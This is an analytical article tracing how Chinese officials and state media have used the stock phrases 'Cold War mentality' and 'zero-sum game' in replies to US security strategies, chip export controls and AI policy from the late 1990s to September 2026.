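# "Cold War mentality" and "zero-sum game": China's stock reply to US policy on AI and chips

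## What the two phrases mean and where they came from, 1990s to 2016

"Cold War mentality" (冷战思维) and "zero-sum game" (零和博弈) are set phrases that Chinese officials and state media use to respond to policies, mostly American, that treat China as an adversary. In recent years, many of those policies have concerned advanced chips and artificial intelligence. On 19 August 2026, for example, a reporter asked the foreign ministry spokesperson Lin Jian about a reported US plan to tell partner countries that they could not join both American and Chinese AI initiatives. Lin replied that all sides should "abandon the zero-sum mentality", according to the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' English transcript, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian’s Regular Press Conference on August 19, 2026* (2026).

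The charge of a "Cold War mentality" is that a country sees other states as enemies and tries to contain them through blocs, as the United States did with the Soviet Union. The zero-sum charge is narrower, that a country counts every gain by its rival as its own loss. A government could fit only the first description if it kept up old alliances while trading willingly with everyone, or only the second if it fought bitterly over market share with no allies. Lin made only the zero-sum charge in August 2026, but just before it he objected to "bloc confrontation" on AI, a phrase that overlaps considerably in meaning with "Cold War mentality".

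The English translations of these phrases vary. About an hour after the ministry's transcript appeared, the state news agency Xinhua published *China opposes camp-based confrontation on AI* (2026), which translated the same Chinese words as "camp-based confrontation". A search of English texts for one fixed wording will miss a good part of the record.

### Who speaks for China

Foreign ministry spokespeople take questions from Chinese and foreign reporters at regular press conferences. The commerce ministry issues its own replies to US chip rules, and the defence ministry responds on military matters. People's Daily is the Communist Party's main official newspaper. Global Times also belongs to the party but has a commercial and nationalist bent, so an editorial there commits the government to much less than a spokesperson's answer does, even when the wording is identical.

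The words are often identical by design. The party calls a set wording of this kind a *tifa* (提法), which some translators render as "formulation" and which roughly means "stock formula". Mao Zedong remarked in 1963 that a single correct formulation could make the whole nation flourish and a single incorrect one could make it decline. In an essay on ChinaFile, an online magazine about China, the journalist Qian Gang argues that the party always uses its *tifa* deliberately. They are also easy to spot, and in 1956 the linguist Li Chi compared them to "the hard and dark knots of the bark of a tree".

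*Political Discourse, Debate, and Decisionmaking in the Chinese Communist Party* (Wang, 2025), a report for the American research organisation RAND, is the fullest recent guide to the *tifa* and describes four marks of one. First, it carries a political judgement that party media repeat word for word, because leaders believe that rephrasing it would change the judgement. Second, it originates with a party leader or leading institution, which rules out popular slogans. Third, it appears in party documents. Fourth, it often settles a conflict between two aims by declaring that the party will pursue both. Leaders argue over the wording in internal channels and publish it once they at least appear to agree. Lower officials then repeat it verbatim to show loyalty.

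"Cold War mentality" meets some of these tests better than others. It has official authority, since the Chinese government has put it in defence white papers and a foreign minister has used it at the United Nations. But it describes a fault in somebody else and doesn't reconcile the party's own competing aims. "Stock formula" is therefore a safer label than *tifa* in Wang's strict sense. Either way, a spokesperson who uses the phrase is almost certainly not improvising.

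### What makes a game zero-sum

"Zero-sum game" has an exact meaning, unlike "Cold War mentality". The term comes from game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Suppose two states, A and B, must each decide whether to build up arms or hold back. The tables below use illustrative numbers, with A's payoff first and B's second in each cell.

**A zero-sum game**

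| | B holds back | B arms |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 0, 0 | −2, +2 |
| **A arms** | +2, −2 | 0, 0 |

The two numbers in every cell add up to zero, so whatever A wins, B loses. A and B have nothing to negotiate about, because no cell is better for both of them than any other.

**A prisoner's dilemma**

| | B holds back | B arms |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | +2, +2 | −2, +3 |
| **A arms** | +3, −2 | −1, −1 |

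Now the sums differ from cell to cell, so both states can gain or both can lose. If B holds back, A gets 3 by arming and only 2 by holding back. If B arms, A loses 1 by arming and 2 by holding back. A therefore does better by arming whatever B does. B reasons the same way, so both arm and end up at −1 each, when they could have had +2 each by holding back.

When Chinese officials complain of a zero-sum mentality, they are in effect claiming that the two countries are in the prisoner's dilemma but Washington behaves as though they were in the zero-sum game. That may be right, but it is hard to show, because arming is the better choice for each state in both tables. Seeing a government arm is therefore not enough to tell whether it believes only one side can win or would hold back if it could trust the other side to do the same.

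To escape the prisoner's dilemma, each state needs some reason to believe that the other will hold back. China's security doctrine of the late 1990s proposed, at least on paper, to give states such reasons.

### The New Security Concept

The doctrine is the New Security Concept, which offered dialogue and common security as an alternative to military alliances. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs paper *China's Position Paper on the New Security Concept* (2002) dates it to 1996, when China proposed that Asia-Pacific countries jointly develop a new idea of security, building trust through talks and safety through cooperation. The phrase "Cold War mentality" could be older than the doctrine.

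By 1998 the phrase was part of Chinese doctrine. In that year's defence white paper, the government wrote that the international situation was relaxing on the whole, but it listed several remaining threats. The first was "hegemonism and power politics", followed by the Cold War mentality, which "still [had] a certain currency", and the enlargement of military blocs and strengthening of alliances. The passage names no country, but NATO was then preparing to admit Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic, and the United States and Japan had just revised their defence guidelines, so most readers would have known which countries it meant. The government went on to say that lasting peace required states to abandon the Cold War mentality and adopt a new concept of security that included respect for sovereignty, open trade and the peaceful settlement of disputes. It added that security dialogues should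 not target any third country.

In the same document, the Chinese government opposed arms sales to Taiwan by any country and said any attempt to bring the Taiwan Strait within the scope of a military alliance infringed Chinese sovereignty. It did not use the words "Cold War mentality" in those complaints, but they show which alliances worried it and why.

The white paper of 2000 is much angrier. NATO had bombed Yugoslavia in 1999 without the approval of the UN Security Council, and the Chinese government now saw local wars increasing again. The paper accused "a certain country" of undermining disarmament by developing two missile defence systems, one to protect its own territory and one to protect forces and allies in particular regions. Elsewhere it named the United States, saying that it was strengthening its alliances in Asia, planning to deploy regional missile defences there, and had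 never stopped selling advanced weapons to Taiwan. It added that some Americans wanted to bring Taiwan into the missile defence system. After these complaints, the paper said that the world's changes "require the discard of the Cold War mentality" and a new security concept in its place. Read in that order, the passage shows that by 2000 the phrase had a fairly definite meaning, covering alliances, missile defences and arms for Taiwan.

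Two years later the foreign ministry turned the complaint into a principle in its position paper on the New Security Concept, which it based on mutual trust, mutual benefit, equality and coordination. Mutual trust required states to look past differences of ideology and social system, "discard the mentality of cold war and power politics", and give up suspicion and hostility. It also required them to brief one another often on their defence policies and major operations. Such briefings resemble a cure for the prisoner's dilemma, since a state that knows what its rival is doing has less reason to arm out of fear. The ministry expressed the non-zero-sum idea without using the term when it said mutual benefit meant that a state should help create the conditions for other states' security while looking after its own.

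The ministry could point to a working model. China, Russia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Tajikistan had signed agreements on military confidence-building and troop reductions along their borders. That process led to the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, a regional security body whose members said it was not an alliance and did not target anyone. The border agreements show that China could build trust with neighbours who had no American bases to defend and no quarrel with it over Taiwan, but they offer little evidence of whether the method would work with Washington.

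The ministry wrote in its 2002 position paper that the idea of security had spread from military and political affairs to economics, science and technology, the environment and culture. So the doctrine covered technology two decades before chips became the main dispute, although the ministry was arguing that states should cooperate in that field.

### Both phrases at the United Nations, 2002

In September 2002 Foreign Minister Tang Jiaxuan used both phrases in a speech to the UN General Assembly. He said that "security is no longer a zero-sum game" because countries had come to see that they shared interests and depended on one another. A few sentences later he explained mutual trust in nearly the same words as the position paper, and called on states to abandon "the cold-war mentality and the power politics mindset". This is an early use of the two phrases together, though there may well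 be an earlier one.

Tang's remark about zero-sum games was a claim that security had changed and one country's safety no longer came at another's expense, while the Cold War mentality was an attitude that states ought to drop. Neither phrase was a retort to another country. Tang was speaking about a year after the attacks of 11 September 2001, spent much of the speech on fighting terrorism together, and accused no country by name in the passage on security. Later spokespersons combined the phrases and addressed them to Washington. In December 2017, for example, the spokesperson Hua Chunying urged the United States to "abandon its Cold War mentality and zero-sum game", according to a report carried by ChinaFile.

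In the same speech, Tang cited China's own export controls as proof of good faith on arms control. He told the Assembly that China had just issued regulations on the export of missiles and related technologies, with a control list, and would go on to tighten its controls on biological and chemical items with both civilian and military uses. Beijing therefore had no objection in principle to a government restricting exports on security grounds. When it later used the two phrases against US export controls on chips, its objection had to be about their purpose, their target or their breadth.

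### From doctrine to retort

By 2009 Chinese officials were using the phrase as a retort. On 15 September that year the Obama administration published its National Intelligence Strategy, which guides American intelligence work for four years, and listed China with Russia, Iran and North Korea among the main challengers to US interests. *Defense Ministry fires back at US for hostility* (Li, 2009) quotes the American complaint that China's pursuit of natural resources through diplomacy and its military modernisation helped make it "a complex global challenge". The foreign ministry spokesperson Jiang Yu urged the United States to discard its "Cold War mindset and prejudice" and correct the report, according to China Daily (2009). A US embassy cable reproduced by the New Zealand news site Scoop records Jiang giving much the same answer at the press conference of 17 September, with the English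 wording "Cold War mentality". The defence ministry responded separately on the same day and called remarks by the US defence secretary "extremely irresponsible".

Washington did not impose broad controls on advanced chips for China until thirteen years later, so the charge is clearly older than the chip dispute. A 2018 Asia Times article, itself sharply critical of Beijing, described the 2009 strategy's portrayal of China as not very hostile. Listing China with three adversaries of the United States seems to have been enough to draw the charge. The article also noted that Beijing had recently used the phrase against Australia, so Washington was not its only target.

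The best available evidence of how common the phrase was in these years is a 2020 search of newspaper archives, *Chinese perceptions of 'Cold War' behavior by the US*, published in Responsible Statecraft, the online magazine of the Quincy Institute, a Washington think tank. The first search was for the words "cold war" in People's Daily. They were frequent when the Cold War began, became less common in the early 1960s, around the time of China's split with the Soviet Union, and came back in the 1990s. People's Daily used them much more in the 1990s and 2000s than it had before the Soviet collapse. From about 2000, its writers applied them mainly to countries whose approach to China they thought needlessly hostile, usually the United States but often Japan, South Korea and India.

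The second search was for "Cold War mentality", in Chinese and in English, across People's Daily and Global Times. In Chinese, references rose gradually in People's Daily and jumped in Global Times in 2015, as relations between Beijing and the Obama administration worsened. The English editions stayed fairly flat until a slight rise towards the end, chiefly in Global Times, well after the phrase had become more common in Chinese.

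These counts deserve some caution because Responsible Statecraft describes no correction for how much each paper printed, and a paper that runs more articles will contain more of almost any phrase. A word search also counts an official's statement the same as a columnist's complaint, and nobody ran the same search for "zero-sum game". Wang would also object that a stock formula's importance depends on who adopts it and in which documents, not on how often a speech or report repeats it. Still, Wang's own report charts how often Chinese newspapers used one formula over two decades, so tracking a phrase across years is a reasonable way to see it spread. The jump in Global Times is good evidence that a nationalist newspaper took to the phrase in 2015, but weak evidence of any change in policy. The slower climb in People's Daily, the more authoritative of the two, does not suggest a sudden decision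 by the leadership.

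## The charge moves from alliances to technology, 2017 to 2022

On 18 December 2017 Donald Trump published his first National Security Strategy, a document that sets out the threats a US administration sees and how it plans to meet them. His administration called China and Russia revisionist powers and wrote that China wanted to displace the United States in the Indo-Pacific. Its complaints about China already included technology. According to The Diplomat's *Trump's National Security Strategy Faces Severe Backlash in China* (2017), the administration accused China of stealing American intellectual property worth hundreds of billions of dollars. It also attributed part of China's military modernisation to access to American innovation, including American universities.

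Questions about the strategy took up nearly all of the foreign ministry's press conference the next day. In a very long reply, Hua Chunying called on the United States to abandon both the Cold War mentality and the zero-sum game. In the remarks that The Diplomat quotes, she defended China's political system and intentions but did not address the accusation of theft.

Hua used both phrases twice more within about six weeks. On 19 January 2018 the Pentagon released its National Defense Strategy, which made long-term competition with China and Russia the military's first priority. The Chinese embassy in Washington responded the same day. Its spokesperson said that people with "a Cold War and zero-sum game mindset" were bound to see only conflict, according to Shine's *Chinese embassy spokesperson denounces US Cold War mentality*. Hua later called the strategy "full of Cold War mentality and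 outmoded notions of a 'zero-sum' game", according to *Chinese Foreign Ministry calls on US to abandon 'Cold War mentality'* from the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN. On 30 January Trump named China and Russia as "rivals" in his State of the Union address, and Hua used both phrases again the next day, according to *Trump is urged to drop confrontation* (Wang, Liu and Chen, 2018).

Michael Swaine, an American specialist in Chinese security policy, examined the reaction to the two strategies in China Leadership Monitor's *Chinese Views on the U.S. National Security and National Defense Strategies* (2018). He ranked Chinese sources by how authoritatively they speak for the regime. Formal statements by the government and the party rank highest, followed by foreign ministry statements, statements by the ministry's spokespeople, and the spokespeople's answers at daily briefings. Swaine found that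 both official and unofficial sources repeatedly blamed the hostile passages in the American documents on a "Cold War mentality", though many also hoped for cooperation. Most of the replies to American technology policy over the next five years came from the daily briefings, the lowest official level in Swaine's ranking.

The three American texts were hostile, but none of them restricted a sale or blacklisted a company. Hua was responding to a description of China, much as Jiang Yu had in 2009. When the commerce ministry's spokesperson, Gao Feng, responded to the same State of the Union address, he talked mostly about trade rules and said he hoped Washington would not politicise trade. Wang and Ma nonetheless used the older phrase in their headline, *China urges US to abandon ‘cold war’ trade mentality*.

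Military rivalry was still the trigger in August 2020. The US defence secretary, Mark Esper, had said that the United States was in an era of great power competition and that China was a bigger problem than Russia. He had also accused Beijing of wanting to rewrite the rules of the international order. Wang Wenbin, another foreign ministry spokesperson, told the United States to discard its "Cold War mentality, zero-sum game mindset, and ideological prejudice". Xinhua reproduced his answer in *Buzzword*, a bilingual vocabulary item with 冷战思维 as its headword. By then Washington had also cut the Chinese company Huawei off from advanced chips, but Esper's remarks were about the military and the international order.

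### Two competition bills

China was making the charge against American technology policy by June 2021, if not earlier. On 8 June the Senate passed the United States Innovation and Competition Act by 68 to 32. The bill set aside $52 billion for chip manufacturing and authorised $120 billion over five years for the National Science Foundation, partly for research in artificial intelligence and quantum science. President Joe Biden welcomed the bill, saying "We are in a competition to win the 21st century", Hong Kong Free Press reported.

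The next day the foreign affairs committee of the National People's Congress, China's legislature, called the bill "full of Cold War mentality and ideological prejudice". Axios' *China* (2021) carried the statement and described the Congress as a rubber stamp, so the committee was hardly speaking independently. Wang Wenbin of the foreign ministry separately said the bill's China-related content was "full of Cold War zero-sum thinking", according to the Macau Daily Times.

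The House of Representatives passed its own version, the America COMPETES Act, on 4 February 2022. It offered the same $52 billion for semiconductors, with $45 billion for supply chains and $160 billion for research. It also contained many provisions on Xinjiang, Hong Kong and Taiwan. Three days later the spokesperson Zhao Lijian called it "filled with a Cold War and zero-sum mentality". Jiang (2022), who translates the remark in *US-China tech war*, notes how closely Zhao followed Wang's reply of the previous June.

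Wang and Zhao both said that how the United States developed its own competitiveness was its own business. Wang objected to Washington "treating China as an imaginary enemy". Zhao told Congress to "delete negative China-related content" and to stop advancing the bill, according to Global Times' *China urges US to stop advancing bill ‘full of cold-war mentality’* (2022). They seem to have been applying the phrases mainly to what the lawmakers had written about China, which Congress could have cut without touching the money for chip factories. The legislative committee also objected to the policy itself, accusing the Senate of trying to deprive China of its right to develop through "technology and economic decoupling".

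### The CHIPS Act and a different formula

Congress went ahead anyway, but without much of the content that Zhao had complained about. It dropped most of the foreign policy provisions, kept the chip money and passed the result in July 2022 as the CHIPS and Science Act, which Biden signed on 9 August. The act provided $52.7 billion in subsidies, along with tax credits, for making and researching semiconductors in the United States, as Cheng and Ma (2022), in *China condemns 'unfair' US chip bill*, reported. In return, a company that took the money had to agree not to expand advanced chip production in China for ten years. It could still expand there in older "legacy" chips, which South China Morning Post's *Tech war* gives as those made with 28-nanometre technology or older. (The nanometre figure labels a generation of manufacturing, and smaller is newer.)

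The ten-year condition directly restricted business with China, and the foreign ministry attacked it in commercial terms. On 28 July, Zhao Lijian complained that parts of the bill would "restrain normal sci-tech cooperation", according to CGTN (2022). Asked about the signed act on 10 August, Wang Wenbin said it would distort the semiconductor supply chain, had "a strong geopolitical undertone" and was another example of American "economic coercion" (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Wang Wenbin’s Regular Press Conference on August 10, 2022*, 2022). He also measured it against World Trade Organization rules. He used neither "Cold War" nor "zero-sum", though he had used both fourteen months earlier about a bill containing the same chip funding.

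Wang criticized Washington harshly at the same briefing, accusing it of "gangster logic" over Taiwan, which Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the House, had just visited.

Other Chinese officials and commentators did use Cold War language. A commentary published by Peking University said the act showed "a palpable Cold War and camp confrontation mentality". A Global Times editorial, quoted in the South China Morning Post, accused Washington of building "camps" in chip making, a criticism also aimed at the proposed "Chip 4" alliance. China's representative at the World Trade Organization later spoke of a "Cold War mentality" when attacking American chip subsidies, according to TechSpot. Since others applied the phrase to the act, its absence from the ministry spokespeople's remarks needs explaining.

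Three weeks later, Wang gave a full version of another stock formula when asked about AI chips. The chip designer Nvidia had disclosed that US officials had told it to stop exporting two of its top AI chips to China. Wang called the order typical "sci-tech hegemony" (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Wang Wenbin’s Regular Press Conference on September 1, 2022*, 2022). He said the United States stretches the concept of national security, abuses state power and "politicizes, instrumentalizes and weaponizes tech and trade issues" to monopolise advanced technology. He added that this violates market rules, disrupts supply chains and will not succeed.

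Wang's wording suits China, which has its own export controls, as Tang Jiaxuan told the United Nations in 2002. Wang accepts national security as a legitimate ground for such controls but complains that Washington has stretched it too far, for a purpose unrelated to security. The phrase "Cold War mentality" does not distinguish between legitimate and excessive uses of that ground.

### The export controls of 7 October

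The order to Nvidia and a similar one to its competitor AMD turned out to be the first part of a larger policy, as the Washington think tank CSIS explained in *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*. The rest followed on 7 October 2022, when the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls for the US Commerce Department, issued two rules. In its announcement, *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), the bureau justified them mainly by the military uses of advanced chips.

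The bureau restricted both chips and the means of making them. It added certain high-performance chips, and computers containing them, to its control list. It also extended its authority to certain chips made outside the United States, so that suppliers could not avoid the rules by manufacturing abroad. And it required a licence for anything going into a Chinese supercomputer.

The bureau required a licence to supply any plant in China that made logic chips (which do the calculating) at 16 or 14 nanometres or below, DRAM memory at 18 nanometres or less, or NAND flash storage with 128 layers or more. It would presume against granting licences for Chinese-owned plants and judge applications for plants owned by foreign multinationals case by case. Americans also needed a licence to help any of these plants develop or produce chips, so the controls covered expertise as well as equipment.

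Mao Ning answered for the foreign ministry the next day and used the September formula. She said the United States "abuses export control measures to maliciously block and suppress Chinese companies" to keep its "sci-tech hegemony", and she condemned the "weaponization and politicization" of technology and trade, according to Associated Press' *China lashes out at latest U.S. export controls on chips* (2022). Neither "Cold War" nor "zero-sum" appears in that report, in the shorter one by Reuters (2022) or in Jeong's fuller paraphrase in *China Says US Semiconductor Export Controls Are "Self-Blockade and Self-Harm"*.

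On 10 October the commerce ministry also called the controls an act of scientific and technological hegemony. The bureau had just removed nine Chinese entities from its "unverified list", which obliges American exporters to follow extra procedures, and added 31 others. *China strongly rebukes US’ chip export controls* (Asia News Network, 2022) reports that an official welcomed the nine removals as proof that the two sides could find solutions when they cooperated. A trade ministry can bargain over a list of companies in a way it can't over a mentality, which may be part of the formula's appeal to it. The formula also gave American exporters something to agree with, since both ministries said the controls hurt those exporters too.

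### The same spokesperson, five days later

The White House published Biden's National Security Strategy on 12 October 2022. The next day, reporters asked Mao Ning about two passages, one on keeping "an enduring competitive edge" over China and one on China as the most consequential challenge to the global order. *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning's Regular Press Conference on October 13, 2022* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2022) records her warning against "the Cold War zero-sum mentality" in her first answer and saying "We oppose the outdated Cold War mentality and zero-sum mindset" in her second. She twice reminded Washington of Biden's "five-noes", Beijing's name for a set of assurances that included not seeking a new Cold War.

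Later in the same briefing, a reporter asked about US Treasury Secretary Janet Yellen's statement that China must not be allowed to use trade as a weapon. Mao returned to the vocabulary of trade, saying that China opposed the "politicization and weaponization of economic and trade issues" and that certain countries were being unilateral and protectionist.

Her answers on technology that week fit the same pattern. On 11 October, she called decoupling "a double-edged sword" and objected to countries abusing their technological advantages (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning's Regular Press Conference on October 11, 2022*, 2022). On 14 October, she returned to the chip rules themselves and accused Washington of "overstretching" national security and abusing export controls (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning's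 Regular Press Conference on October 14, 2022*, 2022). Neither answer contained "Cold War mentality" or "zero-sum game", though she had used both phrases on 13 October.

These transcripts are in English, and the ministry's translators vary their wording. But they are very unlikely to translate 冷战思维 ("Cold War mentality") as "sci-tech hegemony", and translation probably doesn't explain a difference that holds across several briefings and three spokespeople. The press reports of October 2022 were right about the two formulas.

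A month later, Zhao Lijian used the full set of stock phrases in a single briefing, published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs as *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Zhao Lijian’s Regular Press Conference on November 10, 2022* (2022). On chip restrictions, he accused "a certain country" of abusing state power and turning technology and trade into a weapon. On the coming meeting between Biden and Xi Jinping, he said relations between states were "not a zero-sum game". When a reporter quoted the Canadian foreign minister calling China "increasingly disruptive", he criticised those who "cling to the Cold War zero-sum mentality" and stoke bloc confrontation.

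The subject of the question explains most of this pattern. Spokespeople answered questions about trade and chips in trade terms, even when, as with Yellen, they were responding only to a remark. They reserved the Cold War charge for questions about rivalry and alignment, the subjects it was first used for in the 1990s. They made the charge against the competition bills of 2021 and 2022 because those bills concerned rivalry as well as trade and chips.

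Some replies don't fit this tendency. On 1 September Wang answered a question about Japanese missile plans with another stock reply, recalling Japan's history of aggression. On 11 October the head of GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, was due to call Chinese technology a threat to global security, and Mao dismissed this as the "so-called 'China threat'" without mentioning the Cold War.

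The table lists the main replies. It counts merged wordings such as "Cold War zero-sum mentality" as a use of both phrases.

| Date | US act | Speaker | "Cold War mentality" | "Zero-sum" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 Dec 2017 | National Security Strategy | Hua Chunying | Yes | Yes |
| Jan 2018 | National Defense Strategy | Hua Chunying | Yes | Yes |
| 31 Jan 2018 | State of the Union address | Hua Chunying | Yes | Yes |
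| Aug 2020 | Esper on great power competition | Wang Wenbin | Yes | Yes |
| 9 Jun 2021 | Senate innovation bill | Legislative committee | Yes | Not in press reports |
| 9 Jun 2021 | Senate innovation bill | Wang Wenbin | Yes | Yes |
| 7 Feb 2022 | America COMPETES Act | Zhao Lijian | Yes | Yes |
| 10 Aug 2022 | CHIPS and Science Act | Wang Wenbin | No | No |
| 1 Sep 2022 | Halt to Nvidia AI chip exports | Wang Wenbin | No | No |
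| 8 Oct 2022 | Chip export controls | Mao Ning | Not in press reports | Not in press reports |
| 13 Oct 2022 | National Security Strategy | Mao Ning | Yes | Yes |
| 14 Oct 2022 | Chip export controls | Mao Ning | No | No |

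## From chip rules to AI as a whole, 2023 to 2026

Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative on 18 October 2023 at a Beijing forum on the Belt and Road, China's overseas infrastructure programme. Washington had tightened its chip controls the day before. Officials must have drafted the initiative well before then, so it can't have been a reply to that rule, but several of its clauses are plainly about American technology policy.

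In the initiative, the Chinese government said that all countries, whatever their size or social system, have an equal right to develop and use AI. It opposed exclusive groups and ideological lines that hold other countries back, and it opposed monopolies and coercive measures that disrupt the AI supply chain. It also proposed that governments test AI systems according to the risk they pose, that developing countries have more say, and that the United Nations host talks on an international body to govern the technology.

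The foreign ministry had done much the same in 2002, when it turned its complaints about alliances into the New Security Concept. The initiative also gave spokespeople an alternative to the two stock phrases. When a reporter asked about AI, they could object to exclusive groups and then describe what China was offering. By July 2024 they could also cite a UN General Assembly resolution on AI cooperation. *China lambasts Biden administration's new AI rules* (Wang and Zhang, 2025) reports that China led the resolution and more than 140 countries supported it.

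### The Diffusion rule

On 13 January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration issued its "AI Diffusion" rule. The rule put no limit on chip sales to 18 close allies and partners, capped the number of AI chips that most other countries could buy, and kept the existing block on China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. American media reported that the rule was meant to stop China from obtaining through other countries what it could not buy directly.

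More than any earlier chip rule, this one appeared to group countries into a bloc. In 2022 the foreign ministry had answered questions about chips in trade terms and accused Washington of a Cold War mentality only when asked about rivalry and alignment. This rule concerned both chips and alignment. The next day, spokesperson Guo Jiakun began with the usual complaint about abused export controls. He then called AI "humanity's common asset" and accused Washington of splitting the world into tiers to maintain its supremacy, according to Global Times' *AI is humanity’s common asset* (2025).

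Guo came closest to the older charge when he said the policy had "triggered concerns from various quarters about a new tech Cold War". He was describing what other people feared might happen, whereas "Cold War mentality" is a claim about how Washington thinks. Guo did not make that claim or say "zero-sum" in the remarks that Global Times reported. Wang and Zhang put the "new tech Cold War" in their subheading, where a hurried reader could easily take it for Guo's own accusation.

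The commerce ministry had responded the night before, also without using either phrase. It said the rule obstructed normal trade and harmed companies everywhere, including American ones. Nvidia gave that claim some support, calling the rule "misguided" and saying it would do nothing for US security.

### Huawei's chips and Nvidia's

The Trump administration rescinded the Diffusion rule in May 2025, before most of it took effect. At the same time, the Bureau of Industry and Security issued guidance that using Huawei's Ascend chips, the main Chinese alternative to Nvidia's, could violate US export controls. It also warned of the consequences of letting American chips be used to train Chinese AI models. Earlier controls had mostly limited what China could buy, but Washington was now also trying to limit who used Chinese-designed chips.

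Replying for the foreign ministry on 16 May, Lin Jian accused Washington of "long-arm jurisdiction", Beijing's term for applying American law abroad, and of trying to suppress China's chip products and AI industry. Xinhua's *China urges U.S. to stop suppression of Chinese tech enterprises, AI industry* (2025) also reports that he called the American actions protectionist and "unilateral bullying", but it contains neither "Cold War mentality" nor "zero-sum game".

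Two months later, in July 2025, the US government agreed to let Nvidia resume sales of the H20, a weaker chip designed for the Chinese market to fit the American rules. It had stopped those sales in April. On 18 July the commerce ministry did use one of the phrases, calling on the United States to abandon its "zero-sum mentality" and remove more restrictions, according to China Daily's *Cooperation should replace zero-sum mentality* (Wang, 2025).

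The question the ministry was answering explains this odd timing. Reporters had asked about accounts that Washington approved the sales because Huawei could already make equivalent chips and the US government did not want China to develop a domestic substitute. By that account, the United States would sell the H20 to keep Chinese customers from switching to Chinese chips. The sale benefits both buyer and seller, so the ministry was presumably calling the reported motive "zero-sum".

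The rest of the statement was fairly conciliatory. The ministry said that it was approving eligible export licences for items China controls, and that Washington was lifting restrictions in return, under a framework the two sides had agreed in London. But it again complained about the Ascend guidance, and said that "suppression and containment" would lead nowhere. The word "containment" comes from the Cold War, but the ministry did not mention a Cold War mentality.

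Five days later, on 23 July 2025, the Trump administration published its AI Action Plan, titled "Winning the Race". It proposed exporting American AI systems to allies, enforcing chip controls more strictly and countering Chinese influence in international bodies. The best-known Chinese statement of that week came on 26 July, when Premier Li Qiang told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that AI could end up limited to a few countries and companies, and proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. His proposal was more a rival offer than a reply, since he did not name the United States and his officials must have prepared it before the plan came out.

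### Rivalry and partnerships, summer 2026

In June 2026 the two ministries took related questions on consecutive days. On 4 June a reporter asked the commerce ministry about a US move to close "regulatory loopholes" in the chip rules. The spokesperson, He Yongqian, said Washington had repeatedly abused export controls in the name of national security and should drop its discriminatory measures, Xinhua's *China says U.S. abuse of export controls disrupts global semiconductor industrial, supply* (2026) reported. She used neither "Cold War mentality" nor "zero-sum game", as was normal for a question about chips.

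The next day's question was about AI in general, and Global Times' *AI should not be owned by major countries* (2026) presents the answer as a response to Western "hype" about US-China rivalry. Hua Chunying in 2017 and Mao Ning in 2022 had answered questions about rivalry with the charge of "Cold War mentality". This time Mao said that AI should not belong to major countries, "still less [be] dominated by contest and rivalry", and listed the Global AI Governance Initiative, the Shanghai conference and the proposed organisation. Xinhua's *AI not monopoly of major countries or arena of confrontation* (2026) translated the same remark as a warning against "an arena of confrontation". The Chinese phrase, which appears in the headline of Beijing Daily's *外交部：人工智能不是大国专利 更不应滑向竞争对抗* (2026), is 竞争对抗, "competition and confrontation". It is a milder complaint than "Cold War mentality" because it describes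 a situation without blaming anyone in particular.

Lin Jian was similarly restrained in July. On 16 July he opposed "technological blockades" in AI, according to Sputnik's *China Opposes Technical Blockade in AI* (2026). A week later, a reporter asked him about negative remarks on Chinese AI by senior American officials. Lin said only that China opposed politicising technology and trade, and that doing so would disrupt the development of AI and serve nobody's interests, as Beijing News' *外交部：中方一贯反对将科技经贸问题政治化、工具化* (2026) reported. China had used both phrases in response to similar remarks by Mark Esper in 2020.

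He went further on 19 August, after reports that Washington planned to write to the signatories of its Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership. The letter would tell them that they could not also belong to "duplicative initiatives", which very likely include China's proposed organisation. Lin replied that all countries have the right to choose their partners, asked everyone to respect "digital sovereignty", and made the charges of zero-sum thinking and bloc confrontation. In Xinhua's report, he did not mention the Cold War.

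The August letter would have made third countries choose sides, which may be why Lin used stronger words. But Guo Jiakun used neither phrase when he answered a similar question three weeks later. The US embassy in Panama had described a pilot project to certify the origin and shipping routes of chips, minerals and AI equipment, and the reporter suggested that it served the "containment" of Chinese technology. Guo criticised closed "small circles" (小圈子) and "geopolitical calculation", then spoke about what AI could do for Latin America and the Caribbean (Wan, 2026, *外交部：地缘政治算计不利于全球南方实现技术发展*).

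### The reply to Dario Amodei

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, published an essay on 12 September 2026 calling on the industry to slow down. He wrote that a worldwide slowdown would require cooperation with China and that a Chinese lead in AI would be a grave danger to the world. He asked Washington to "not sell powerful AI chips or semiconductor manufacturing equipment to China". *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that Amodei also wanted the government to stop chip smuggling and Chinese companies' use of data centres abroad.

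Relations over AI were already tense. On 8 September three US agencies had accused Chinese companies of "distilling" American models on an industrial scale, that is, of training their own models on the American models' answers. Mao Ning responded the next day by asking Washington to honour what the two presidents had agreed and to "refrain from making unfounded accusations", as Global Times' *US should refrain from making unfounded accusations against China* (2026) reported. She also called for more cooperation on AI between the two countries. The commerce ministry was harsher and accused the United States of seeking a monopoly.

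In an editorial on Sunday 13 September, Global Times said Amodei's essay was full of "containment provisions" aimed at China and was in essence a "Cold War playbook" for AI. Asked about the subject on Monday, Guo Jiakun of the foreign ministry said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global AI governance and serve no one's interest. ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026), an Associated Press story, attributes the Cold War phrase only to the newspaper.

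Stan's headline for The Next Web attributes the phrase "Cold War script" to "Beijing". The headline may not be based only on the editorial, since Stan also quotes the commerce ministry on the essay. But Guo spoke a day after the editorial appeared and could have repeated its phrase if the ministry had wanted to adopt it.

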